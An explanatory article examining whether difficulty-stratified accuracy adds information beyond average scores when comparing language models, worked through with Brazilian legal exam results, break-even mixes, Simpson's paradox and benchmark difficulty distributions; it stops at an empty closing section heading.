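# Accuracy on easy and difficult exam questions: what it adds to a language model's average score

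## Average scores, difficulty subsets and the argument to be tested

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in reply. Researchers often measure one by giving it an exam and reporting the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Exams mix easy and difficult questions, and a single percentage does not show which ones the model got right, so some researchers report a separate percentage for each group. Models sometimes rank differently on the easy questions than on the difficult ones.

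Caparroz, Roitman and colleagues (2025), in *LegalScore*, tested 14 models in late 2024 on Brazilian exams for lawyers, judges, prosecutors and other public officials. On one of these, the 2023 exam for federal tax auditors, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 118 of the 140 questions correctly (84%) and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 112 (80%). GPT-4o was slightly ahead on the easy questions, by 93% to 89%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on the difficult ones by 77% to 61%.

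Six questions in 140 is a small difference, but 16 percentage points on the difficult questions looks like a large one. The argument to be tested is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore the better reasoner and that the total scores did not show it. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the answer matters little for choosing between them, but it matters for the method, which researchers still apply to current models.

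### How a model sits an exam

A person or a script sends the model a question, its answer options and an instruction. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which tells the model to output only the letter of its choice and then asks which land form results from the constructive force of a glacier, with four options from A to D. The scorer finds the letter in the model's reply and checks it against the answer key. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses a pattern-matching rule to find the letter and generally counts a model's first attempt, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It also tests models "zero-shot", meaning without showing them worked examples first.

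Caparroz and colleagues also tested models zero-shot, but nine researchers submitted the questions by hand, one at a time, using the same Portuguese prompt. In it, they told the model to consider itself a candidate, said that only one alternative was correct and asked how confident it was. Nearly all the exams offered five options per question; the bar exam offered four. Gemini 1.5 Pro often failed to choose, probably because it treated a hypothetical case as a real legal problem, and the researchers then told it that a candidate has to submit an answer. Most models explained their choices at some length, but only the chosen letter counted towards the score.

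Aggregate accuracy is the share of all questions in an exam or benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models) that a model answers correctly, with every question counting equally. Difficulty-stratified accuracy is the same share calculated separately for groups of questions sorted by difficulty, so it needs a sorting rule. Caparroz and colleagues based theirs on answers from a Brazilian website where anyone can try past exam questions. They labelled a question "difficult" if fewer than half of the people who answered it there got it right, and "easy" otherwise.

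### Difficulty subsets since 2018

Researchers were dividing test questions by difficulty before today's chatbots existed. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) released the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of 7,787 science questions from school tests for children aged about 8 to 13. They argued that simple programs could answer many of the questions in earlier collections, so scores mostly reflected what such programs could do. They therefore ran two simple programs on the ARC questions. One searched a huge body of Web text for a sentence that matched the question together with one of the options. The other checked whether words from the question and an option appeared near each other more often than chance would predict. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

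The Easy set includes a question about what a barometer measures, since many sentences on the Web put "barometer" next to "pressure". The Challenge set includes a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" often appears with "hardness", which is one of the wrong options. School grade had almost nothing to do with the sorting, since eighth-grade questions made up about 41% of each set.

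Systems at the time scored much lower on the Challenge Set than on the Easy Set. One neural model, DGEM, scored 59% on the Easy Set and 27% on the Challenge Set, where guessing gives 25%. None of the systems that Clark and colleagues tried did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge questions.

BIG-Bench Hard followed in 2022 and sorted whole tasks instead of single questions. It drew on BIG-bench, which held 204 tasks from 450 contributors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), BIG-Bench Hard kept 23 tasks that had enough examples, had answers that were simple to mark, and on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. By the time *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) appeared, the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* replaced each of the 23 tasks with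 a related but harder one, often one that needs more steps of reasoning. The new tasks were revised until two reference models both scored below 70%.

Other benchmarks call their difficult subset "Diamond". GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond as the 198 questions that two experts both got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset when the benchmark came out. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index of model intelligence because it was saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to separate the models. The index has since added the 40 hardest of the 70 problems in a science test named CritPt and a "Diamond" version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test that Scale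 AI built with the Center for AI Safety.

Most of these subsets are used only as harder exams. A score on GPQA Diamond alone is still an average, over a narrower range of questions. Finding out whether a model's accuracy drops as questions get harder requires scores on both the easier and the harder questions, which ARC provides. *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test of reading engineering drawings, provides them for current models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini-3.5 Flash scored 48.6% and 47.4% on its Medium questions, a gap of about one point, and 44.6% and 34.5% on its Hard questions, a gap of about ten.

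Legal exams became a popular test of language models largely because of one result. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, and newspapers and law professors repeated the figure. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) put the score at about the 62nd percentile of people sitting the exam for the first time. He also pointed out that people sit the exam closed-book, whereas a model trained on so much text in effect sits it open-book.

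Legal exams are still attractive as tests because they come with official answer keys, pass marks and human results for comparison. In the Brazilian tax auditor exam, for example, GPT-4o scored 112 and the best human candidate scored 111. Researchers continue to build such tests, including *TW-LegalBench* (2026), which covers the law of Taiwan.

### Recall and reasoning

Much of the interest in difficult questions rests on the idea that they test reasoning. Both reasoning and its usual opposite need definitions. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) noticed that ARC's makers had sorted 100 questions by the types of knowledge and reasoning they required without clearly defining those types. Boratko and colleagues proposed definitions and had ten annotators apply them. Two notions are enough for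 legal exams.

Knowledge recall means retrieving a fact, rule or precedent that the question does not supply. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives typical examples, such as questions about which court decided a matter or whether a given norm exists.

Reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps needed to get from the facts and rules to the answer, where a dependent step is one that uses the result of an earlier step. Suppose a question states the time limit for an appeal, the rule for counting days, the relevant holidays, and the dates on which the judgment was served and the appeal filed. The candidate has to work out when the period starts, count forward to the last day, move that day if it falls on a holiday, and compare the result with the filing date. This takes four steps and doesn't require the candidate to recall any legal rules. If the question left out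 the time limit, it would be more difficult because the candidate would have to remember the limit, but its reasoning depth would still be four.

Depth is easiest to count in arithmetic. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and counted each calculation marked in a problem's model solution as one step. Across three small language models, accuracy fell from 91.2% on problems with one or two steps to 66.7% on problems with seven or more. The Brazilian labels record only how many people got a question right, and people can get a question wrong because it requires a long chain of inference or because it depends on one obscure regulation.

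### The case for splitting

People who favour splitting scores by difficulty start from the fact that an average doesn't show how a model did on easy and hard questions separately. Clark and colleagues warned that readers can easily mistake a rising score for progress on both, when the progress may be almost entirely on the easy questions.

In *EIP*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue most forcefully that accuracy cannot distinguish "routine pattern matching from advanced reasoning", because a model gets the same credit for one arithmetic fact as for a calculus derivation of many steps. Changing the mix of easy and hard questions may also change how the models rank. They propose a score that gives a model more credit for solving difficult questions, where a question counts as more difficult when capable models fail it. They applied this score to 30 models and 35,550 questions from six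 benchmarks.

The weighted score ranked the models in nearly the same order as plain accuracy. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.85, where 1 means identical orders, and most of the changes were between neighbouring models. For example, GPT-4o had the higher plain accuracy, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had the higher weighted score because it answered 5% more of the medium and difficult questions correctly. The best argument for splitting results by difficulty is probably that it helps separate models with nearly equal averages, which people often have to choose between. The average is already enough to tell a strong model from a weak one.

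Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a more modest argument in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. If two models do equally well on easy questions but very differently on hard ones, they will get nearly the same score on a benchmark made up mostly of easy questions. A buyer whose own work is mostly hard will then wrongly conclude that the models are about equally suited to it. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Their argument does not depend on why a question is difficult, because the buyer has reason to care about the gap even if every hard question requires knowing an obscure fact.

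### From a split to a reasoning gap

Zhang and colleagues go further than that when they speak of advanced reasoning, and *LED-BENCH* similarly describes its Hard questions as generally needing more involved reasoning. Neither work sets out every step between a difference in percentages and a difference in reasoning ability. For the two models in the tax auditor exam, the steps would be these:

1. The labels order the questions by difficulty for models. The Brazilian labels come from people's answers, so this premise assumes that what people find difficult, models find difficult too.
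2. The differences between the subsets exceed chance. A fresh set of questions of the same kind would produce much the same pattern.
3. The percentage scale, guessing and faulty answer keys do not produce the differences. Percentages stop at 100, a random choice among five options is right a fifth of the time, and an error in the key turns a right answer into a wrong one.
4. The difficult questions are difficult because they need more reasoning, in the sense of greater reasoning depth, and not because they call for rarer knowledge.

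Conclusion: the split reveals a gap in reasoning ability that the average hides.

The argument needs all four premises. If only the premise about reasoning is false, splitting the questions by difficulty may still reveal a real difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but that difference could be in how much Brazilian tax law each model learned in training.

A weaker claim, only that splitting the score by difficulty gives a useful description, requires far fewer assumptions. For example, of the questions that most users of a study website got wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 77% right and GPT-4o got 61% right. To accept these figures, a reader has to know how the researchers chose the difficulty labels and trust the marking, but need not believe that models find the same questions difficult as people do, or that the questions test reasoning. Chance matters only when someone generalizes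 beyond these 140 questions, for instance to pick a model for next year's exam.

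## How the mix of easy and difficult questions decides a ranking

A model's total accuracy is an average of its accuracy on the easy questions and its accuracy on the difficult ones, with each counting in proportion to the number of questions of that kind:

total accuracy = (share easy × easy accuracy) + (share difficult × difficult accuracy)

The shares of easy and difficult questions add up to 1. They depend on the exam, while the accuracy on each kind of question depends on the model. An examiner can therefore change which of two models comes first by replacing some easy questions with difficult ones.

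Take two invented models. Model A gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of difficult questions right, and model B gets 80% and 70%.

| Share of difficult questions | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% | A by 10 points |
| 20% | 82% | 78% | A by 4 points |
| 33.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% | tie |
| 50% | 70% | 75% | B by 5 points |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | B by 20 points |

Raising the share of difficult questions by ten percentage points lowers A's average score by four points and B's by one. The models tie when one third of the questions are difficult. A leads when the share is smaller than that, and B leads when it is larger.

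The same calculation works for any such pair. Let g be A's lead on the easy questions, h be B's lead on the difficult ones, and d be the share of difficult questions. A's overall lead is (1 − d) × g − d × h, which is zero when

d = g / (g + h)

For A and B this gives 10 / (10 + 20), so they tie when one third of the questions are difficult. The result depends only on the leads, so a much weaker pair would tie at the same point if one model scored 60% on the easy questions and 20% on the difficult ones, and the other scored 50% and 40%. The larger B's lead on the difficult questions, the fewer of them it needs to come out ahead.

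### Reversals, widening gaps and Simpson's paradox

A and B are an example of a reversal, where one model leads on the easy questions and the other on the difficult ones. Only a reversal has a break-even share. Suppose that model C scores 95% on easy questions and 70% on difficult ones. It leads A by 5 points on the easy questions and by 20 on the difficult ones, which is a widening gap. Its overall lead on any exam is between 5 and 20 points, depending on the mix. If C led by 5 points on both groups (a uniform lead), its overall lead would be 5 points whatever the mix.

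In the engineering-drawing test LED-BENCH, GPT-5.6 Luna's lead over Gemini-3.5 Flash was wider on Hard questions than on Medium ones, so no mix of those questions would put Gemini-3.5 Flash ahead. When a gap widens like this, the average may make it look smaller than it is on hard questions, but the models are still in the right order.

If two models answer the same questions, the one with higher accuracy on both the easy and the difficult questions must also have higher accuracy overall. Its overall lead is the average of its leads on the two groups, weighted by each group's share of the questions, and both leads are positive.

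This does not contradict Simpson's paradox, in which a lead within every group disappears or reverses in the total, because the paradox can occur only when the groups make up different proportions of the totals being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example with 52 patients. Treated men recovered more often than untreated men (61% against 57%), and treated women more often than untreated women (44% against 40%), yet the overall recovery rate was 50% with or without treatment. Women recovered less often than men, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

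The paradox can therefore arise among language models only if they face different mixes of questions. Suppose C sat a paper on which half the questions were difficult, and A sat one on which only a tenth were. C would score 82.5% and A 86%, so A would look better although it is worse on both kinds of question. Something similar can happen when a model refuses some questions and the scorer leaves them out of its total. Caparroz and colleagues reduced this risk by pressing Gemini 1.5 Pro for an answer. It can also happen on leaderboards such as LMArena (now called Arena), where people vote for the better of two models' replies to the same prompt. Since only two models answer each prompt, different models can face different mixes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes, covering 53 models, in *Who Defines "Best"?*.

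Even then, the paradox can't occur if one model's lower score on the two groups of questions is above the other model's higher score, because the first model will have the higher average whatever mix of questions each model answers.

### Difficulty as a continuous scale

Dividing questions into only two groups is crude, because a "difficult" question may be only slightly harder than an "easy" one. Sun and colleagues instead use models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty, z, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Each model's curve, s(z), gives its expected accuracy on questions of difficulty z.

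They treat a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty, written ν_B. If the benchmark has n questions, each one places a weight of 1/n at its own difficulty. The score is an integral:

score = ∫ s(z) dν_B(z)

The model's average score is the average height of its curve at each question's difficulty. If the questions have only two difficulties, the integral for this average becomes a sum of two terms, one for easy questions and one for difficult questions.

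A user may care about a different distribution, the target, written μ. For example, μ could be the spread of difficulty in the work that a law firm wants to hand over. Let D_B be one model's lead over another on the benchmark, and D_μ its lead under the target. Sun and colleagues prove that

|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L × W₁(ν_B, μ)

The left side is the error from using the benchmark's mix instead of the target's. L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes as difficulty rises. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the benchmark's questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. If the lead under the target is larger than L × W₁, the benchmark ranks the two models in the same order as the target.

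Models A and B illustrate this. Easy questions are at 0 on the scale and difficult ones at 1, and B's lead rises in a straight line from −10 points to +20, so L is 30 points. If half of the user's own questions are difficult, B's true lead is 5 points. An exam with 40% difficult questions is a distance of 0.1 from this target, because a tenth of the questions would have to move the whole length of the scale. The error is then at most 3 points, so B must also lead on the exam, and it does, by 76% to 74%. With only 20% difficult questions, the distance is 0.3 and the error can reach 9 points. That is more than B's true lead of 5, so the ranking can flip, and in this case A does come first.

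The theorem gives a condition under which a ranking is safe, but the ranking may still be right when the condition fails. Using the theorem requires L, which depends on both models' curves, and Sun and colleagues report no estimate of L for any real pair of models. The theorem also treats questions of equal difficulty as interchangeable. If a firm's difficult questions are about tax and the exam's are about criminal procedure, a model's curve may differ between them.

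Sun and colleagues measured how far the question difficulties in 25 popular benchmarks were from a uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to every part of the difficulty scale. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, science, medicine and three other fields, but not law. Ten had a distance of at least 0.10, which means their questions would have to move an average of at least a tenth of the scale to become uniform. The science test ScienceQA had the largest distance, at 0.178, while the medical exam set MedQA was at 0.157 and GPQA Diamond was at 0.080. These distances do not show whether a benchmark has too many easy questions or too many hard ones, or whether any two models would change places in the ranking.

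A benchmark can also have no questions in some part of the difficulty scale. In 8 of the 25 benchmarks, the widest empty stretch covered at least a tenth of the scale. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to such a stretch can go undetected no matter how many times the model repeats the test. They also trained three models to improve in an empty stretch of AIME, a 30-question mathematics exam, using a different year's edition for each model. None of the gains was statistically detectable on the original questions, but all three were after they added one question from the empty stretch. In the 2024 edition, the gain rose from 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points, so accuracy on the added question must have risen by about 72 points. Because they aimed both the training and the new question at the gap, the result shows that a benchmark can miss an improvement, but not how often this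 happens.

### How far real rankings move

Sun and colleagues found that rankings changed when they changed the mix. They took eight mathematics benchmarks and removed questions from the crowded parts of the difficulty scale, which left a more even spread. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks combined. The largest change was on Minerva-Math, which ordered 18 of the 66 possible pairs of models differently from the other benchmarks before the removal and 11 afterwards. The average across all eight benchmarks fell from between six and seven pairs to five, and on three benchmarks the agreement stayed the same. Removing questions at random made almost no difference on average, so the change in mix probably mattered. However, the other seven benchmarks have uneven mixes of their own, so closer agreement with them does not show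 that an even spread is the right one.

Zhang and colleagues weighted questions by difficulty instead of removing any. Among the 30 models they ranked, switching from plain accuracy to the weighted score changed a model's rank by 1.6 places on average and never by more than four. Six models kept the same rank. The ten most accurate models moved by one place on average and the ten least accurate by 2.4.

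An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how heavy the weights can be. The weighted score put Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, ahead of DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, although Qwen2-0.5B got 20% of all questions right and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite got 30%. They explain this by Qwen2-0.5B's 5.5% on the hard questions, against 2.4% for DeepSeek-Chat-Lite. By the break-even formula, hard questions would have to make up more than three quarters of an exam before plain accuracy gave the same order. Few users have such a mix in mind. Their example of Gemini 1.5 Pro overtaking GPT-4o is also less clear than they suggest, because an appendix shows that Gemini correctly answered only 0.6% more of the difficult questions and 2.9% fewer of the medium ones.

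Changing the mix of topics can move models much further in a ranking. Jung and colleagues sorted the LMArena prompts into 53 middle-level categories and ranked the models within each. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. These rankings are based on people's preferences, which don't always match correctness. For mathematics problems where two judge models both rated the same reply correct and the other incorrect, voters had chosen the correct reply 74% of the time.

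### Which mix is the right one

The exam's own mix of easy and difficult questions is right for some purposes, such as judging whether a model would have passed last year's bar exam. But examiners chose that mix to select human lawyers, so a firm that wants help with contracts has no particular reason to use it.

Many benchmarks have a mix of easy and difficult questions that nobody chose for any purpose. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, where the makers define a range of tasks and draw questions from it at random, and 27.0% relied at least partly on readily available questions. On LMArena, the mix depends on what people type. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts were about programming or AI, and that over 1,000 were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters still picked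 a winner for 79% of the greetings, and those votes count towards the ranking.

Even with a better sample of questions, evaluators have to choose the mix of easy and difficult ones. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of all similar questions. According to the report, no single formula suits every evaluation, and evaluators have to choose one that fits their goals. Estimating accuracy on the wider set tells a buyer more about similar questions, but if those questions are also similar in difficulty, the mix stays the same.

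The alternative is to start from the intended use. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people pick categories of prompts, weight them and watch the ranking change, and they tried it with ten practitioners. In their example, a team building a tutoring app for teenagers would leave out programming prompts and topics too advanced for its pupils. This is probably the best approach when people know what their own work involves, but it is harder to apply to difficulty than to topic. A team can usually tell whether a question is about history, but not how difficult it is on a scale that someone else estimated from the answers of 12 models.

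There is no neutral way to rank models without knowing what they will be used for. A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows this, although they designed it to show something else. They invented two models that each answered 85 of 100 questions correctly, including all 70 easy ones. The first solved five hard questions and ten medium ones, and the second solved four hard and eleven medium. Zhang and colleagues defined the "ground truth" to be that the first model was better because it solved one more hard question, and they treated the tie in plain accuracy as a flaw in that measure. But someone whose work consists of medium questions should prefer the second model, and someone whose work has the same mix as the test has no reason to prefer either.

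### The argument for a uniform spread

Sun and colleagues offer the uniform distribution as a default for people who know nothing about which difficulties matter, and they say that an uneven mix is fine if it matches the purpose. Their argument is about the worst case. If people know only one model's average lead over another across the whole difficulty scale, and not where that lead comes from, an uneven mix might give little weight to the questions on which the model is ahead. They prove that the uniform mix is the only one under which the measured lead can never fall below the average lead.

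Suppose B leads A by 5 points when easy and difficult questions count equally. B might be 10 points behind on the easy questions and 20 ahead on the difficult ones, or 20 ahead on the easy questions and 10 behind on the difficult ones. On an exam with 80% easy questions, B would trail by 4 points in the first case and lead by 14 in the second. On an exam with equal numbers of each, B would lead by 5 in both cases. A cautious evaluator who wants to preserve the 5-point lead should therefore choose equal numbers.

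But the 5-point lead was already an average over equal numbers of easy and difficult questions. If the evaluator had started from a 5-point lead on an exam with 80% easy questions, the same reasoning would pick the 80% mix as the only safe one. Sun and colleagues likewise define the average lead by weighting every part of the scale equally, so their premises already contain the uniform mix that appears in their conclusion. Someone who doubts that all difficulties should count equally has no reason to accept those premises.

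The result also depends on how difficulty is scaled. If a question counts as difficult when z is above 0.5, half the questions on an exam spread evenly over z are difficult, and B beats A by 5 points. Replacing each z by its square root gives another scale from 0 to 1 with the questions in the same order. The same difficult questions now lie above 0.71, so they make up only 29% of an exam spread evenly over the new scale. This is below the break-even share of one third, and A wins by about a point. If z were squared instead, 75% of the questions would be difficult and B would win by 12.5 points.

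Sun and colleagues have a good reason to use their scale for estimating difficulty. In their item response model, if guessing is ignored, equal steps in difficulty multiply a model's odds of a right answer by the same factor. But this doesn't show that equal stretches of the scale deserve equal weight when someone is choosing a model for legal work.

They also rescale each benchmark separately, with its easiest question at 0 and its hardest at 1. One extreme question can therefore move all the others. If the raw difficulties run from −2 to 2, a question at 0 lands at 0.5, but adding a single question at 6 moves it to 0.25. Separate scales also mean that a uniform mix on a school science test covers different difficulties than a uniform mix on a mathematics competition. All six benchmarks with 50 questions or fewer are less than 0.10 from uniform, which may be partly because larger sets are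 more likely to contain an extreme question that squeezes the rest together. The ten benchmarks more than 0.10 from uniform were compared with only one possible reference mix, and another scale would probably give a different list.

If the accuracies for easy and difficult questions are published separately, readers can apply their own mix of questions instead of one chosen for everybody. A rough estimate of the mix is often enough. A firm that expects between 40% and 70% of its questions to be difficult should prefer B to A, whatever the exact share within that range. But the firm has to mean the same thing by "difficult" as the people who sorted the exam questions.

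## Brazilian legal exams: rankings on easy and on difficult questions

Caparroz and colleagues scored models separately on the easy and difficult questions in 20 Brazilian exams, so their results show how often such a split changes the ranking of real models. The exams contain 1,840 multiple-choice questions in total. Ten are consecutive editions of the bar exam, from June 2021 to July 2024. The other ten are for public posts: three for federal judges, two for federal prosecutors, two for labour prosecutors, one for federal tax auditors, and two editions of ENAM, a national exam that people must pass before they can compete to become judges.

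Twelve of the 14 models were general-purpose and came from foreign companies. Besides Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, they included Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2, Grok-2, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and two more OpenAI models, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer o1-mini. Brazilian companies trained the other two, Sabiá-3 and Amazônia AI, on Portuguese text about Brazil.

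The researchers ran the tests on public chat websites from October to early December 2024. They used OpenAI's own site for its models, mostly used Poe (a service that offers many companies' models) for Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, and used LMArena for Grok-2 and Nemotron. A chat website may add instructions to the user's prompt, so the websites could account for part of a difference between two models. The researchers opened a new chat for each exam but apparently not for each question, so earlier questions and answers would have stayed in the conversation.

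Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 13 Brazilian multiple-choice exams, including the bar exam. Gemini 3 Pro answered 95.0% of the questions correctly.

### The headline index

Caparroz and colleagues ranked the models with an index that does not use the difficulty labels. For each exam, they took a model's percentage, subtracted the average of all 14 models, and divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the models' scores were. On the tax auditor exam, the models averaged about 95 correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 118 was 1.52 standard deviations above that average, and GPT-4o's 112 was 1.13 above.

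They then added these values across each career's exams and rescaled the sums so that the best model got 10 and the worst got 0. For the overall ranking, they used only the order of the models within each career. The top model in each of the six careers received 14 points, the second 13, and so on down to one. Claude finished with 83 of a possible 84 points, GPT-4o with 72 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 66.

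This method gives a model one extra point for each place it ranks higher, whether it leads the next model by one question or by twenty. It also gives the single tax auditor exam as much weight as all ten bar exams together. Only the appendix reports the scores for easy and difficult questions, listed by exam, and nobody combined them into a ranking.

### The tax auditor exam, question by question

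Candidates sat the tax auditor exam in two sessions on 19 March 2023. Qconcursos, the practice website that supplied the difficulty labels, lists 80 questions for the morning session in *Questões de Concurso Público Receita Federal 2023 para Auditor-Fiscal (manhã)*. The other 60 questions were in the afternoon session.

Caparroz and colleagues give percentages for each session that are enough to work out how many questions were easy and how many were difficult. In the morning session, GPT-4o got 66 questions right, including 96% of the easy ones and 65% of the difficult ones. This fits 46 easy questions, of which it got 44 right, and 34 difficult ones, of which it got 22 right. The same division fits the other 13 models. For the afternoon session, 34 easy and 26 difficult questions fit the results of all 14 models.

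| Questions | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, easy | 46 | 45 | 44 |
| Morning, difficult | 34 | 25 | 22 |
| Afternoon, easy | 34 | 27 | 31 |
| Afternoon, difficult | 26 | 21 | 15 |
| Both sessions, easy | 80 | 72 (90%) | 75 (94%) |
| Both sessions, difficult | 60 | 46 (77%) | 37 (62%) |
| Whole exam | 140 | 118 (84%) | 112 (80%) |

The combined percentages for easy and difficult questions differ slightly from the published ones, which average the two sessions' percentages as if the sessions were equally long. This makes little difference to Claude and GPT-4o, but it creates a false gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini on difficult questions. Their published accuracies are 61% and 60%, although each model got 37 of the 60 questions right.

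GPT-4o answered 3 more of the 80 easy questions correctly than Claude did, a lead of 3.75 percentage points. Claude answered 9 more of the 60 difficult questions correctly, a lead of 15 points. The break-even share of difficult questions, at which the two models would tie, is therefore 3.75 / (3.75 + 15), or 20%. Difficult questions made up 43% of the exam, so Claude came first overall. The total score ranks the models in the same order as the difficult questions do, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was ahead on the easy questions and that Claude's lead came entirely from the difficult ones.

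Claude beat GPT-4o by 70 to 63 on the 35th bar exam and was ahead on both easy and difficult questions. Only 10 of the exam's 80 questions were difficult, which is below the break-even share, so GPT-4o would have led by 1.4 points if both models' accuracies had stayed the same. Their accuracies changed along with the mix, so a break-even share from one exam is a poor guide to another.

The reversal also comes entirely from the afternoon. In the morning Claude led on both kinds of question, by one easy question and three difficult ones. In the afternoon GPT-4o led by four easy questions and Claude led by six difficult ones. Claude did slightly better that afternoon on the difficult questions (81%) than on the easy ones (79%). The sessions probably differed in more than difficulty, since o1-mini's accuracy dropped from 86% in the morning to 52% in the afternoon.

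Claude answered 46 of the difficult questions correctly, well ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came second with 39. GPT-4o ranked first on the easy questions but joint sixth on the difficult ones. Small differences in score had a large effect on rank, since ten of the 14 models got between 35 and 39 difficult questions right, and GPT-4o was only two correct answers behind Gemini.

On the easy questions, the same ten models ranged from 53 correct answers to 75. The easy questions separated these ten much more than the difficult questions did, although people who favour splitting scores often expect difficult questions to spread the models out. The difficult questions did separate Claude at the top and three weak models at the bottom from the ten in between.

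### The same two models on the other exams

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had some general advantage on difficult legal questions that GPT-4o lacked, the same pattern should appear on other exams. Claude led on both groups of questions on eight of the 20 exams, and GPT-4o did on two. On four exams they tied on one of the groups. The remaining six were reversals:

| Exam | Difficult questions | Claude: easy / difficult | GPT-4o: easy / difficult | Total correct, Claude and GPT-4o |
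|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax auditor | 60 of 140 | 89% / 77% | 93% / 61% | 118 and 112 |
| 32nd bar exam | 24 of 80 | 80% / 75% | 82% / 67% | 63 and 62 |
| 40th bar exam | 17 of 80 | 85% / 82% | 87% / 76% | 68 and 68 |
| 41st bar exam | 18 of 80 | 84% / 89% | 87% / 83% | 68 and 69 |
| 33rd bar exam | 12 of 80 | 84% / 58% | 82% / 67% | 64 and 64 |
| 38th bar exam | 26 of 80 | 89% / 81% | 81% / 88% | 69 and 67 |

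Claude was ahead on the difficult questions in the first four exams and GPT-4o in the last two. Judging which model reasons better by these leads would favor Claude on the tax auditor exam and GPT-4o on the 38th bar exam.

The percentages in the bar exam rows also exaggerate the differences, because each exam has so few difficult questions. On the 33rd bar exam, GPT-4o got eight of the 12 difficult questions right and Claude got seven, which makes a gap of nine points. The gaps on the other four bar exams are one or two questions. Only the tax auditor exam has a reversal with a sizeable lead on the difficult questions, and even that lead, nine questions out of 60, might be partly due to chance.

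Several of the exams without a reversal also fit the simple reading badly. On the first ENAM, Claude led GPT-4o by much more on the easy questions, which most people got right (81% to 58%), than on the difficult ones (61% to 56%). On the 2022 exam for federal judges in the south of Brazil, Claude led by 82% to 68% on the easy questions, and the two models tied at 64% on the difficult ones.

### The exams for federal judges

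The strangest results come from the exams for federal judges. Each of Brazil's regional federal courts holds its own exam, and the first stage has 100 multiple-choice questions. TRF3, the court for São Paulo and Mato Grosso do Sul, held its exam in 2022.

On that exam, Mistral Large 2 got 35% of the easy questions right and 63% of the difficult ones. Among the 14 models, it ranked eighth on the easy questions, second on the difficult ones and fifth overall. The percentages fit 49 easy and 51 difficult questions, so it got 17 and 32 right, a gap too wide to be explained by the small number of questions. Claude got 27 of the easy questions and 26 of the difficult ones right.

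On the exam of the southern court, TRF4, Claude got 64% of the difficult questions right and Mistral Large 2 got 45%. Mistral also did worse there on the difficult questions than on the easy ones, as one would expect. These results conflict with those from the other exam, which was held in the same year and covered the same subjects. If difficult questions measured reasoning, one would conclude from the other exam that Mistral is a much better legal reasoner than Claude, with a surprisingly poor grasp of basic law.

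Mistral was an extreme case on the TRF3 exam, but the difficulty labels were weak predictors of which questions the other models got wrong. Seven of the 14 models scored higher on the difficult questions than on the easy ones. The models' average accuracy was 42% on both groups.

On the 2023 exam of TRF1, which covers the Federal District and 12 states, nine of the 14 models did better on the difficult questions than on the easy ones, and a tenth, Claude, got 67% on both. The models averaged about 50% on the 70 easy questions and 55% on the 30 difficult ones. Grok-2 got 49% of the easy questions right and 63% of the difficult ones. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which finished last in the overall ranking, did better on the difficult questions, with 43% against 37% on the easy ones.

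Testing 14 models on 20 exams gives 280 pairs of easy and difficult scores. In 45 of those pairs the model did better on the difficult questions, and 21 of the 45 come from just the three exams for judges. On seven exams, including the tax auditor exam and both exams for federal prosecutors, no model did better on the difficult questions. The difficulty labels therefore usually match how models perform, but on two of the exams for judges they are almost unrelated to performance, which an average over all 20 exams would hide.

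### Faults in the data

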